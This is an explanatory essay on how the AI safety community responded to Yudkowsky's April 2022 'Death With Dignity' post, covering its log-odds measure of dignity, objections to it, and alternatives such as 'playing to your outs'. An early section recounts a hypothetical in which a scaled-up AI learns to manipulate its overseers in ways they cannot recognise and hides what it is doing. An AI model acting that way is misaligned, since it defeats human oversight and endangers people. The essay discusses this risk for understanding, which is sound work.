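# How the AI Safety Community Responded to MIRI's "Death With Dignity" Post of April 2022

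## What MIRI's founder announced in April 2022

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky founded and one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making such AI safe, that survival was out of reach, and that people working on the problem should aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity". The post drew more than 500 comments. Years later, people in AI safety were still arguing over whether he was right, whether he should have said it, and how the post had affected its readers.

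### The alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of system that does not exist yet and could think and plan across most fields at least as well as people can. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes alignment techniques as ways of steering such a system's goals, drives and values well enough that it does not kill everyone on Earth. Engineers cannot write the right goals directly into a modern AI. They train it by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of numbers step by step toward outputs that score well. In 2022, nobody could tell from the finished numbers what goals the system was pursuing.

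In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky briefly explained why he thinks the problem is so hard. In his example, developers train a weak AI that cannot yet fool them. Whenever it tries to manipulate people, they mark the output as bad, and training removes the behaviour. When they scale the system up, it gets better at modelling the world and searching for actions that get results, and manipulating people is useful for a great many goals. Yudkowsky expected this general skill to carry over to the stronger system better than the narrow correction would, so the AI would find manipulations its overseers could not recognise. The developers could not then label the failure and retrain the system, because they would already have been killed by it.

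One anonymous guest in the chat disagreed, arguing that a system good enough to solve complex problems for people would need deep corrections rather than surface patches, and that signs of trouble would appear beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that a very intelligent system would also have reason to hide what it was doing. Much of his pessimism depends on this answer.

### MIRI, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's standing

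Yudkowsky, who dropped out of school in eighth grade and taught himself, started MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities of people who would take the risks of AI seriously, and from 2013 into mathematical research on how an idealised agent reasons and decides.

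Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009, and its best-known texts are his essays on how to reason well, which readers call the Sequences. It became the main online forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to correct for their own biases and think in probabilities. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. LessWrong also drew people into effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent of respondents had first heard of the movement on LessWrong.

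Many who opened the post in April 2022 had therefore learned how to think about AI, and in some cases about reasoning itself, from Yudkowsky, who was now telling them that the work had failed. A profile by Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, which DT Next reprinted in 2025, called him "a central figure in modern AI history" but noted that some dismiss him as a crank. Inside the community, the risk was instead that people would defer to him too much. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warned readers against giving his confident views too much weight, observing that most people forming an opinion on the subject have some inclination to defer to those they respect or regard as experts.

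### From "largely failed" to "more dignity"

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it kept private. It hoped to find a different foundation for AI, one that people could understand from the bottom up, so that alignment would not depend on systems trained by gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Speed was part of the reason for stopping, because Soares thought even a sound idea would not help if it matured after AGI arrived.

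His verdict applied only to the 2017 programme. MIRI continued with other mathematical research, and some of its staff were trying to rescue the 2017 ideas. Money was not the problem either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, had given $4.38 million that year, and MIRI held no winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before it made a case to donors. But its leaders had lost faith in their own approach without becoming more hopeful about other people's, so they had no favoured plan left. Soares described the institute as regrouping.

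Yudkowsky had spoken of dying with dignity in a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. A participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he could dictate it. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said one could hope for a miracle, meaning that his picture of the situation was wrong in some way that favoured humanity. Preparing for a miracle of unknown shape, he said, probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he thought most likely. He did not think cooperation between the leading companies would be enough, because he expected somebody else to build AGI within three months or two years of the first group, and he said nobody knew how to align, in that time, a system powerful enough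 to prevent it.

In a conversation that MIRI published later the same month, Yudkowsky used dignity almost as a scale for grading incompetence. He considered it undignified for developers to train an AI directly on the tests that should have caught it plotting against them, worse to see it fail those tests and proceed anyway, and worse still never to have thought of having such tests. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) ended the series of conversations on 2 March 2022. In it, Yudkowsky again distinguished a scenario with an unrealistic amount of dignity from a realistic one in which everybody dies much faster. Anyone who had kept up with these long transcripts knew both the pessimism and the phrase by April, but many people had not, and they encountered both at once in a post with MIRI's name in the title.

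### The post itself

Yudkowsky began with his conclusion, that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and then went through the research that had given others hope. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem and at least knew that it had not. Paul Christiano works on ways for people to supervise powerful AI with the help of other AI systems, and Yudkowsky gave Christiano's complicated schemes no chance of working before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought that Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks might at best let somebody at DeepMind give a speculative warning.

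Yudkowsky imagined what would follow a warning that an AI system may be planning to kill people. Managers ask what to do, and nobody can tell them, since detecting such a plan does not show how to build a system without one. Because the evidence is uncertain and rival projects are close behind, the managers carry on, and the warning signal soon disappears. Even if DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He had been somewhat kinder in the chat, where he said that ten more people like Christiano might make something go right and that Olah was exceptional in doing work that could lead to anything important.

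Yudkowsky observed that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people reframe the task, above all emotionally, as helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, a species whose engineers warned their managers, and whose managers had reasons for going ahead, dies with more dignity than one that never noticed the danger. Formally, he measured dignity by the log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance counts as much as doubling an even smaller one, so the new goal leads to the same actions as the old goal of survival. He admitted that the post also had a subtext. If his view of the problem turned out to be wrong in some helpful way, the people who had been working seriously all along would be best placed to use the opening, though he told readers not to set their hearts on that happening.

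In the second half of the post, Yudkowsky answers questions from an imagined reader. The reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up. He says no, because that would not improve anyone's odds, though he was partly taking time off himself. He explains that he had fought hardest when the odds of survival seemed closer to even, and had somewhat burned himself out.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that someone with a clever plan may act as if it will work because otherwise everybody is dead anyway. In one of his longest answers, he argued that people who reason this way do it more than once, assuming away each unpleasant fact they meet. After three assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. In his view, the worlds that survive contain people who stayed in touch with their actual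 situation until something unexpected turned up.

Yudkowsky ruled out public panic because it would associate a true belief with people who could not control themselves. He ruled out comforting lies because people who have been lied to will not cooperate when a real chance appears. He also ruled out drastic and unethical acts. He argued that someone who would rob a bank for charity has overlooked most of the consequences, and he saw no sense in violating one's ethics for a plan that would fail to save the world anyway. He conceded that speaking plainly might drive some readers to desperation, but said he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and that had not worked either.

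The imagined reader then notes the date and asks whether all this is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but immediately adds that the post is a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters become that desperate. The reader is relieved, but Yudkowsky replies that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in. When the reader asks how to decide, Yudkowsky says by finding out what is true. The reader still wants somebody to tell him the answer, so Yudkowsky refers him to the many serious people who think AGI is thirty years away and tells him to have fun.

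### What he meant seriously

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote in a forum comment that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed the comment. Bensinger said the rest of the post was an honest account of what Yudkowsky believed, including the advice, which described an attitude Yudkowsky had found motivating and recommended to people who shared his pessimism. He added that the zero probabilities were loose language for very small ones, and that the title was funny because neither expecting catastrophe nor a way of keeping up one's spirits is a strategy.

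MIRI had not adopted a policy of dying with dignity. It had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook or his way of coping with it. According to Bensinger, a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low. He did not see this as much of a change, since Soares had reportedly put the chance of making advanced AI safe at 5 percent back in 2014, though Soares was more hopeful for a time afterwards. Views varied more among the wider staff. A year earlier, Bensinger had asked MIRI researchers for their p(doom), the community's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Five replied, with 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Bensinger himself said that five answers cannot represent the institute, but they show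 that not everyone there put the chance of success below 5 percent.

Bensinger could only guess why Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did. He suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become more pessimistic and less sure which actions would help, and had come to think that candid conversation across the whole community made survival more likely. Later evidence supports the claim that their pessimism was sincere. Lawfare, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found Yudkowsky's outlook unchanged since the post.

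Replies began under the post and spread to other forums. Some readers defended the new goal as a sane way to keep working. Others accepted the bleak estimate, at least for argument's sake, but rejected the attitude, as in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Some thought the estimate far too confident, some wanted to shift from technical research to policy, and some objected to the April Fools' framing. Some reported months of despair, while others decided to take up alignment research because of the post. Critics also charged that such forecasts help cause the failure they predict, or that they are the mark of a cult.

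## The case for the framing: small gains in the odds of survival

Yudkowsky's defenders started from the premise that people who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, even when acting would still help a little. A short LessWrong post, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, gives examples of how this might happen to an alignment researcher. One gives up and lies in bed all day, too depressed to work. Another spends a salary from a technology company on short-term pleasures.

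The post lists three ways a researcher could stay motivated when survival is unlikely. They could change their psychology so that long odds no longer drain their effort. That would be best, but people have a poor record of doing it. They could come to believe that something they do will make survival likely. Or they could change their goal from humanity surviving to improving its odds of survival. Yudkowsky proposed this last option.

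Changing either a belief or a goal may lead people to act in ways that no longer serve what they originally wanted. The defenders think false belief does more damage, because beliefs depend on one another. A researcher who decides that a favourite method must work will have to explain away experiments in which it fails, and may then misjudge which AI systems are safe to build. A researcher who changes goals instead can still believe what the evidence supports. A comment under the post compares this to soldiers in a nearly hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath rather than tell themselves that a miracle is coming.

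The new goal also allows partial success. Survival is all or nothing, and nobody will know the outcome until the end, but a researcher can make survival slightly more likely this year. Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, illustrated the point with someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The prize is so large that they cannot bear to give it up, so all their plans have to assume that time travel is possible. If they settle for inventing a flying car, they can base their plans on the facts. The comparison makes the new goal look somewhat better than it is, because a flying car is worth having by itself, while a slightly better chance of survival is worth nothing to people who die anyway.

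The argument works best for people who would otherwise slip into false hope or give up. Others can think survival is very unlikely and still aim to win, and critics of the post offered them different slogans.

### Log odds and the logistic success curve

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds. Let p be the probability that humanity survives. The odds of survival are p divided by 1 − p, the chance of success over the chance of failure, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

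log odds = log₂ (p / (1 − p))

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. An even chance has odds of 1 to 1, or 0 bits. A chance of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1, or 2 bits, and a chance of 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits. The scale has no end in either direction, because certainty would take an infinite number of bits.

One more bit changes the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point:

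| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −2 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Yudkowsky placed humanity at the far left, where even hard work barely raises the probability of survival. If the vertical axis also shows log odds, the curve becomes a straight line, and a step at the far left looks as large as a step in the middle.

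He had explained the curve in 2017 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company that wants to build drones for buying and selling goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, gives no serious thought to how somebody might cheat the drones. Amber, an investor, asks a security expert named Coral to advise him. Coral puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks that very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That would multiply the chance of success by five, a gain of about 2.3 bits, but rounded to a tenth of a percent, the chance would still be 0.0. A project that started with a 15 percent chance would be on the steep part of the curve, and Coral could see good reason to look for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent.

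Coral concludes that people sometimes have to triage their efforts and abandon what they cannot save, whereas in 2022 Yudkowsky used the same curve to encourage people to continue. The situations differ, since Amber can look for a better drone company but there is no other humanity to turn to. Still, deciding how much sleep, money or time with family to give up for a better chance of survival requires the ordinary probability, not log odds. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* noted that improving humanity's chances by 2 percent might be worth a lot of pain, but that the trade looks quite different at 0.02 percent. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this in his own life, since he had worked hardest when he thought the odds were close to even and was now trying a little less hard.

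The framing therefore matters most to people who share his estimate. *Success without dignity*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places humanity higher up the curve, where events could go many ways and extra effort is most valuable. Anyone who agrees can stay motivated by the percentage chance of survival, because a good project raises it noticeably.

Readers also disagreed over whether the logarithm was needed. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one person asked why Yudkowsky did not just use probability, a term everybody understands, and suspected him of hiding a simple idea behind a difficult word. Another replied that a probability with about thirty zeros after the decimal point is harder to think about than "32 units" of trouble. A third suggested that people may find it easier to care about removing a zero from a tiny number than about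 increasing it slightly. These replies defend the logarithm as an emotional aid, which is also how Yudkowsky introduced it.

### What optimists and pessimists can agree on

Paul Christiano, whose research Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post, gave the measure its best-known defence. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked valuing actions by their effect on the log odds of survival. He liked this partly because he thought it helps people with very different estimates of the risk talk to each other.

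In Christiano's example, Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and Christiano puts it at 20 percent. Researchers then make a breakthrough that both consider very important. They learn to translate an AI system's knowledge from its own alien concepts into terms people can understand, and this also gives them ideas for attacking other problems. Christiano might then lower his estimate to 10 percent, and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98.

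Measured in odds, Christiano and Yudkowsky agree almost exactly on how much the breakthrough helped, though they differ on how likely survival was before it. Christiano's odds of survival rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, which is a gain of 1.17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 2.25). Yudkowsky's rise from 1:99 to 1:49, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits. They seem to disagree about the gain when it is measured in percentages, because the breakthrough halves Christiano's estimate of the risk and reduces Yudkowsky's by about a hundredth.

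Another commenter made the same point by imagining two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark. They don't know how many dials it has, but they learn that the first digit is 3. Each dial has ten positions, so one digit is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the lock has three dials, they need another 6.64 bits to open it, and if it has ten, they need almost 30. They can disagree about the number of dials and still agree that they have made 3.32 bits of progress. (Strictly, these are bits of probability rather than of odds, but the two are nearly equal when the chances are small.) The commenter applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its outputs. An optimist and a pessimist might both count it as a useful part of the solution, since engineers no longer have to specify by hand what they want, even if the pessimist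 still expects the remaining parts to be missing.

In a third illustration, which uses no logarithms, a plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know that the shore lies to the west but not how far away it is. The optimist thinks it is just over the horizon, and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. They can still agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west.

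All three examples depend on people recognising progress when they see it. The swimmers know which way the shore is, and Christiano supposes that he and Yudkowsky would be equally impressed by the breakthrough. Alignment researchers often disagree about which direction is progress. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's own schemes had no chance of working, so he would presumably have given them very few bits, while Christiano was spending his career on them. Log odds let people discuss the value of a piece of work separately from the overall risk, but disagreements about that value may be just as hard to settle.

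Another reader, replying to Christiano, used a simple model to explain why one might expect constant gains in log odds. In this model, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold t. That quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped spread with centre m and width s. The chance of success is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − t)/s)), and its log odds, in natural logarithms, are (m − t)/s. Each unit by which better research raises m adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the value of t, so an optimist who assumes a low threshold and a pessimist who assumes a high one will calculate the same gain.

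The result depends on the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same improvement would add more bits for a pessimist than for an optimist. Nobody knows which shape is right. One reader told Christiano they had never seen an argument about the chances of success rigorous enough for the mathematics to matter. Christiano claimed only that thinking in log odds gave him better intuitions about the size of an effect and made it easier to compare projects.

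### Planning on a comfortable improbability

Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that people who reason "if there's a chance, it has to be this" very often doom themselves at the start. Yudkowsky had spent much of the post attacking this habit, and his defenders regard protection against it as a main benefit of the new goal.

The habit is a mistake because humanity could survive even if a particular scheme fails. People who fall into it assume that everybody is dead anyway in that case, so they think only the case in which the scheme works matters. Suppose that fifty equally likely surprises could each make alignment much easier. Someone who has staked everything on one of them is ready for only one of the fifty hopeful cases, and may have wasted money or trust that people would need in the others. Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare in ways that would help whichever surprise arrived. One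 commenter gave the example of electing a president who reasons well about risk. That would not align an AI, but it would make the government more likely to listen if a scientist wrote with an urgent warning, as Albert Einstein did to Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

Repeating the error makes it much worse, because the probabilities of independent assumptions multiply. If a plan depends on five assumptions that each have a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about a quarter of one percent. Each assumption with a one in ten chance adds 3.32 bits of improbability, the same as one dial of the combination lock. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, but only once, and he observed that people who do this rarely keep count.

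He also thought that people overestimate how likely each step is to work. In his view, alignment resembles rocketry and computer security, where designs fail in ways nobody foresaw, but it will be harder. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50 percent chance in practice. If it seemed 40 percent likely to work, he would give it no real chance. These rules of thumb have no data behind them, and under them very few plans have a real chance of working. Someone with more confidence in testing and repair would lower the odds less.

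Taken too far, the warning would rule out almost all research, since any successful route to safe AI probably needs several uncertain things to go right. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the warning but allows a researcher to work on one component that every plausible route would need, even if the other components are unlikely to arrive in time. The researcher chooses this work because it will be useful if the other components exist, without assuming that they do.

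The habit is most dangerous when it excuses harm. One critic under the post argued that people should break ordinary moral rules for a plan that improved the odds even slightly, such as by one part in a hundred thousand, because only results matter, not effort. A defender answered that most people who think they have found such an improvement are wrong, often even about whether the plan helps or hurts. The same issue came up when a commenter called rank-biserial proposed desperate measures, including mass propaganda to halt computer chip production. Yudkowsky asked how likely these were to work, and how likely the world was to survive if they gained it three or six more years. Rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low.

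Yudkowsky appears to judge plans such as propaganda campaigns more strictly than research, which earns credit for any small gain. The difference makes sense if such plans might lower the odds of survival, since a claimed gain of a hundredth of a bit means little when the plan could also lose a whole bit. An honest attempt to understand neural networks might achieve nothing, but it rarely makes matters much worse, whereas a propaganda campaign could easily discredit everyone who works on the problem.

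### The expected-utility objection

A commenter raised a technical objection to the measure. In the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s, a consistent person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If only survival matters, survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, so an action's expected utility is the probability of survival it gives.

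Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures rank actions in the same order when each action leads to a known probability of survival. The rankings can differ when an action could lead to any of several probabilities and the person averages the log odds.

The commenter compared a fixed 0.5 percent chance of survival with a lottery in which a fair coin sets the chance at either 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The lottery gives a 0.55 percent chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. In log odds, however, 0.1 percent is −9.96 bits and 1 percent is −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while the fixed option scores −7.64. Someone who maximises expected log odds will therefore choose the fixed option, even though it gives a lower chance of survival. They value the lottery the same as a fixed chance of only 0.32 percent.

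The score also depends on when one calculates it. Before the coin toss, the chance of survival is 0.55 percent, or −7.50 bits, which is better than the sure option. If one instead averages the scores people would calculate after seeing each possible result, the same lottery scores −8.30 bits, which is worse than the sure option. Learning how the coin landed therefore lowers the score by 0.8 bits on average, though it doesn't change anyone's chances. The commenter warned that a person who took the measure literally might avoid learning facts that bear on survival.

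A second reader noticed a related effect: pessimists might be wrong about how bad things are, and an extra bit raises the chance of survival far more if that chance is really near 50 percent. Suppose somebody is 90 percent sure that the chance of survival is 0.1 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent possibility that it is 50 percent. They can fund a project that adds one bit only if the gloomy view is right, or another that adds one bit only if the hopeful view is right. The gloomy project scores 0.9 expected bits and the hopeful one 0.1, but the gloomy project raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points and the hopeful one by 1.67. The measure therefore favours the project that improves the chance of survival by about one eighteenth as much.

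One commenter replied that a unit of measurement need not measure value, since people count their wealth in dollars without thinking that the millionth dollar matters as much as the first. This would answer the objection if dignity were only a unit, but Yudkowsky had also told readers to set their hearts on it.

In his own reply, Yudkowsky compared the situation to gambling. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all one's money and a 49 percent chance of losing it returns 2 percent on average, but a gambler who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about a 0.12 percent chance of having any money left. Somebody who expects many more chances to bet should stake a fraction of their money each time and try to increase it by a fraction. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly criterion. For these odds it gives a stake of 2 percent, and it has the same effect as maximising the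 logarithm of one's wealth.

Yudkowsky thought people should pursue log odds for similar reasons, if they expect more opportunities to improve them but none to add a large amount of probability at once. It must also be true that, if they do well enough, they will eventually get near the top of the curve, where further gains are worth less. Over the long run, he wrote, people should aim for absolute probabilities. In the short run, they pursue dignity through gains that can accumulate, at least until they are "out of the curve's basement". Another reader found this so helpful that they wanted it in the post.

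The reply concedes that log odds are not what anyone should ultimately want. They are a good guide to the next step only while more steps will follow. At the last decision before somebody switches on a dangerous AI, a person should choose the 0.55 percent lottery.

The better choice at an early stage depends on how much the odds of survival will improve later. If later work will triple the odds whichever option people choose now, the lottery gives an average chance of 1.62 percent and the sure option 1.49, so the lottery is still better. The sure option overtakes it only if later work multiplies the odds by about 30 or more, a gain of nearly five bits. By then the odds in the lottery's better outcome are high enough that further increases add less to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky, however, expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, then more bad news, and then death. On that forecast,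 the gambling analogy gives little reason to refuse the lottery. The analogy supports log odds best for people who are more hopeful than he was.

The original objector also argued that pessimists cannot consistently expect to become optimists over a series of projects. If they expect their estimate of survival to rise, they should raise it now, because a sound estimate already includes what they expect to happen. The projects still have a point, since each improves the odds compared with leaving it undone.

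Despite these doubts, the objector thought the measure could be useful in practice, and compared it to a method computers use to solve puzzles with many constraints. The program changes one value at a time to reduce the number of constraints its answer breaks, even though only an answer that breaks none is useful. Similarly, designers of game-playing AI who want a system to finish a game reward it for picking up a key or clearing a level. An intermediate score can guide a search that would otherwise get no feedback until it succeeded, as long as a higher score usually means the final goal is closer.

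### Whom the attitude suits

Few people would calculate bits before deciding what to do, but a defender in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought they could judge dignity by feel. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't choose by asking which one makes death less likely. They may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, and so prefer one worth four units to one worth three. The commenter compared this to tidying up a computer program when nobody knows where the faults are. Dignity here had to mean acting sanely and caring about the result, rather than avoiding a fuss or looking respectable.

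The same commenter said that the framing makes sense only if people's sense of dignity is more sensitive than their sense of the odds. That is plausible for some choices, such as whether to run a safety test before releasing a system. It is less clear for choosing between lines of research, where experienced people disagree about what a serious effort would look like. Nobody in these discussions offered evidence that people's sense of dignity tracks survival.

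Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking, valued the attitude because she thought it "sane and healthy" not to get stuck having to believe, or pretend, that a plan will work. She did not know that humanity would fail, and could not tell whether Yudkowsky was overconfident or she was more ignorant. She compared the change to dropping out of an illusion and noticing one's feet on the ground. In her limited experience, living this way was more joyful and gave her more access to creativity, even when death looked more likely than her usual behaviour had implied.

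Her reasoning applies whether the chance of survival is 1 percent or 70, because people can depend on a false certainty at any level of risk. She also recognised that the post could produce a bad imitation of what she recommended, in which a person gives up the illusion that some plan will definitely save everyone but adopts an equally fixed story in which everyone dies. She linked this to what another commenter had called "ineffective doomerism", a settled expectation of catastrophe that takes the place of useful action. One reader replied that they felt a wider range of emotion nearer the ground but did not find it more joyful, and another said that her description rang true but had been false at some periods of their life.

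Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, thought the framing would help a minority, though not a tiny one, of the people working on such risks. He had met many who habitually said false things for strategic reasons or adopted optimistic assumptions, and he saw the post as a warning to them. He also loved the angriest reply to it, in which the commenter AI_WAIFU refused to make dignity a goal and promised to get to work. Bensinger thought each attitude guards against a different failure, since people who insist on winning can lose sight of reality and people who try to die with more dignity can lose their motivation.

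He therefore advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, because each person is best placed to become the leading expert on themselves. He would not recommend Yudkowsky's framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future, because he expected people's minds to differ too much. This claim is much weaker than the post's, which is that dignity is the right response to the situation, but it is easier to defend. It assumes that readers can try an attitude and then drop it. A commenter on *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* made the same assumption, proposing that everybody try the mindset for an hour or two and reasoning that those it harmed would not use it.

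Another defender argued that people who have already faced the likelihood of death may stay calmer when a dangerous AI is close than people who first confront it in the middle of a crisis. The commenter thought that if something unexpected saves humanity, it will probably happen at that point, and the people in a position to act will need to stay calm. The commenter ranked this above the other reasons for preferring dignity, but admitted to knowing almost nothing about psychology.

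If that is right, people may need the attitude only for a while. One commenter described a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any human. The commenter wrote that this period had been important, but that mourning was not the right state of mind for hour-to-hour work. The commenter expected that many people, once the post had persuaded them to stop deceiving themselves, would do better day to day with a goal that sounded more like winning.

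## The case against the framing: aim to win even at long odds

Some readers wanted the goal framed as winning from the start. In the angriest reply under the post, the commenter AI_WAIFU refused to describe the goal as helping humanity die with dignity, whatever humanity's chances were, because on an emotional level that was "tantamount to giving up".

Part of the objection was that dignity is a poor motivator. AI_WAIFU described having to negotiate with a primitive part of the brain before it would spend energy on a plan, and expected an offer of dignity to fail. Offering it a volcano lair with catgirls, a stock joke in the community about utopia, would work better. AI_WAIFU also did not want to look back, if humanity survived, and remember having aimed for a good death. AI_WAIFU expected the post to push other people towards "ineffective doomerism" rather than the hard work Yudkowsky had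 in mind. The comment ends with a resolution to think carefully about the next move, make a plan, play some anime soundtracks and get to work.

None of this is an objection to Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds. One reader gave Yudkowsky's post more weight than AI_WAIFU's reply because Yudkowsky had spent years discussing the problem with other people. Rob Bensinger answered that he took AI_WAIFU to be challenging a psychological claim about which attitude keeps people motivated and clear-headed, not a claim about AI. Experience in alignment research counts for much less on that question.

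Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had not stopped trying or told others to stop, except perhaps in the closing lines about April Fools' Day, which seemed meant for a small part of his audience. The post supports this reading, since Yudkowsky says outright that dignity does not mean giving up. But AI_WAIFU was complaining about how the goal feels, and a goal can feel like surrender even to someone who knows its official definition. A commenter who shared the unease thought the phrase "death with dignity" might express an attitude incompatible with winning, but conceded that people sometimes do their best work once they stop needing to see a path to victory.

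### Heroism in place of dignity

AI_WAIFU also accused Yudkowsky of betraying his own fiction. Harry Potter in Yudkowsky's fan fiction and the Comet King in Scott Alexander's novel *Unsong* refuse to accept that they cannot fix death or hell. Many LessWrong readers had learned from such characters how a rational person behaves in a desperate situation.

One commenter replied that those heroes have magic, but thought the correct answer was that they don't exist, so their attitude is irrelevant to the one real people should take. Others thought this dismissed the heroes too quickly, because two rationalist writers had created them to exemplify rationalist heroism and placed them in allegories of real problems. A reader might therefore treat the stories as arguments and find them more convincing than the post. Another commenter added that popular characters are evidence of the attitudes people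 like to adopt.

Fiction isn't evidence about the odds, because an author decides whether the hero wins. It may be weak evidence about motivation, which was AI_WAIFU's subject, but enjoying a character for a few hundred pages is very different from working like one for ten years. One reader wanted to be like the little girl who faces a meteor with a baseball bat, but didn't expect to always have the strength.

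The commenter who brought up popular characters suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post. They believed that among people with equally accurate beliefs, those with a positive attitude do better than those with a negative one, though they cited no research. The change would leave the post's estimate of the odds intact, and might only make the post less accurate about Yudkowsky's mood.

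The substitution works well for the formal measure, since a project that doubles the odds of survival could earn one bit of heroism instead. It suits the advice against drastic acts less well, because heroes in stories regularly stake everything on one desperate plan, and the author lets it succeed. Yudkowsky wanted a word that would make readers less likely to try such plans.

### Playing to one's outs

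Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, developed the best-known alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He finds three claims in the post: that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and that they should do so by adopting the mindset of dying with dignity. He assumes the first two for the sake of argument and rejects only the third.

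His slogan comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Eli Rose suggested the comparison while discussing the post with Ladish and Seraphina Nix. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. An out is a draw that would still win the game. The player should work out which cards those are, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and make the moves that would win if that happens. Suppose two of the forty cards left in the deck would win, but only if the player has saved the resources to use them. Spending those resources on defence might make the defeat look closer, but it would give up a 5 percent chance of winning on the next draw.

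Ladish thought looking for outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. The phrase made him picture somebody peaceful who had stopped fighting, whereas a card player looking for outs is careful and engaged.

Ladish also disagreed with Yudkowsky about hope. He did set his heart on survival, and found that imagining a glorious future helped him get up in the morning. He had detached his "grimometer", meaning that he no longer let his mood follow the state of the world. That advice came from an older essay by Nate Soares, MIRI's other leader.

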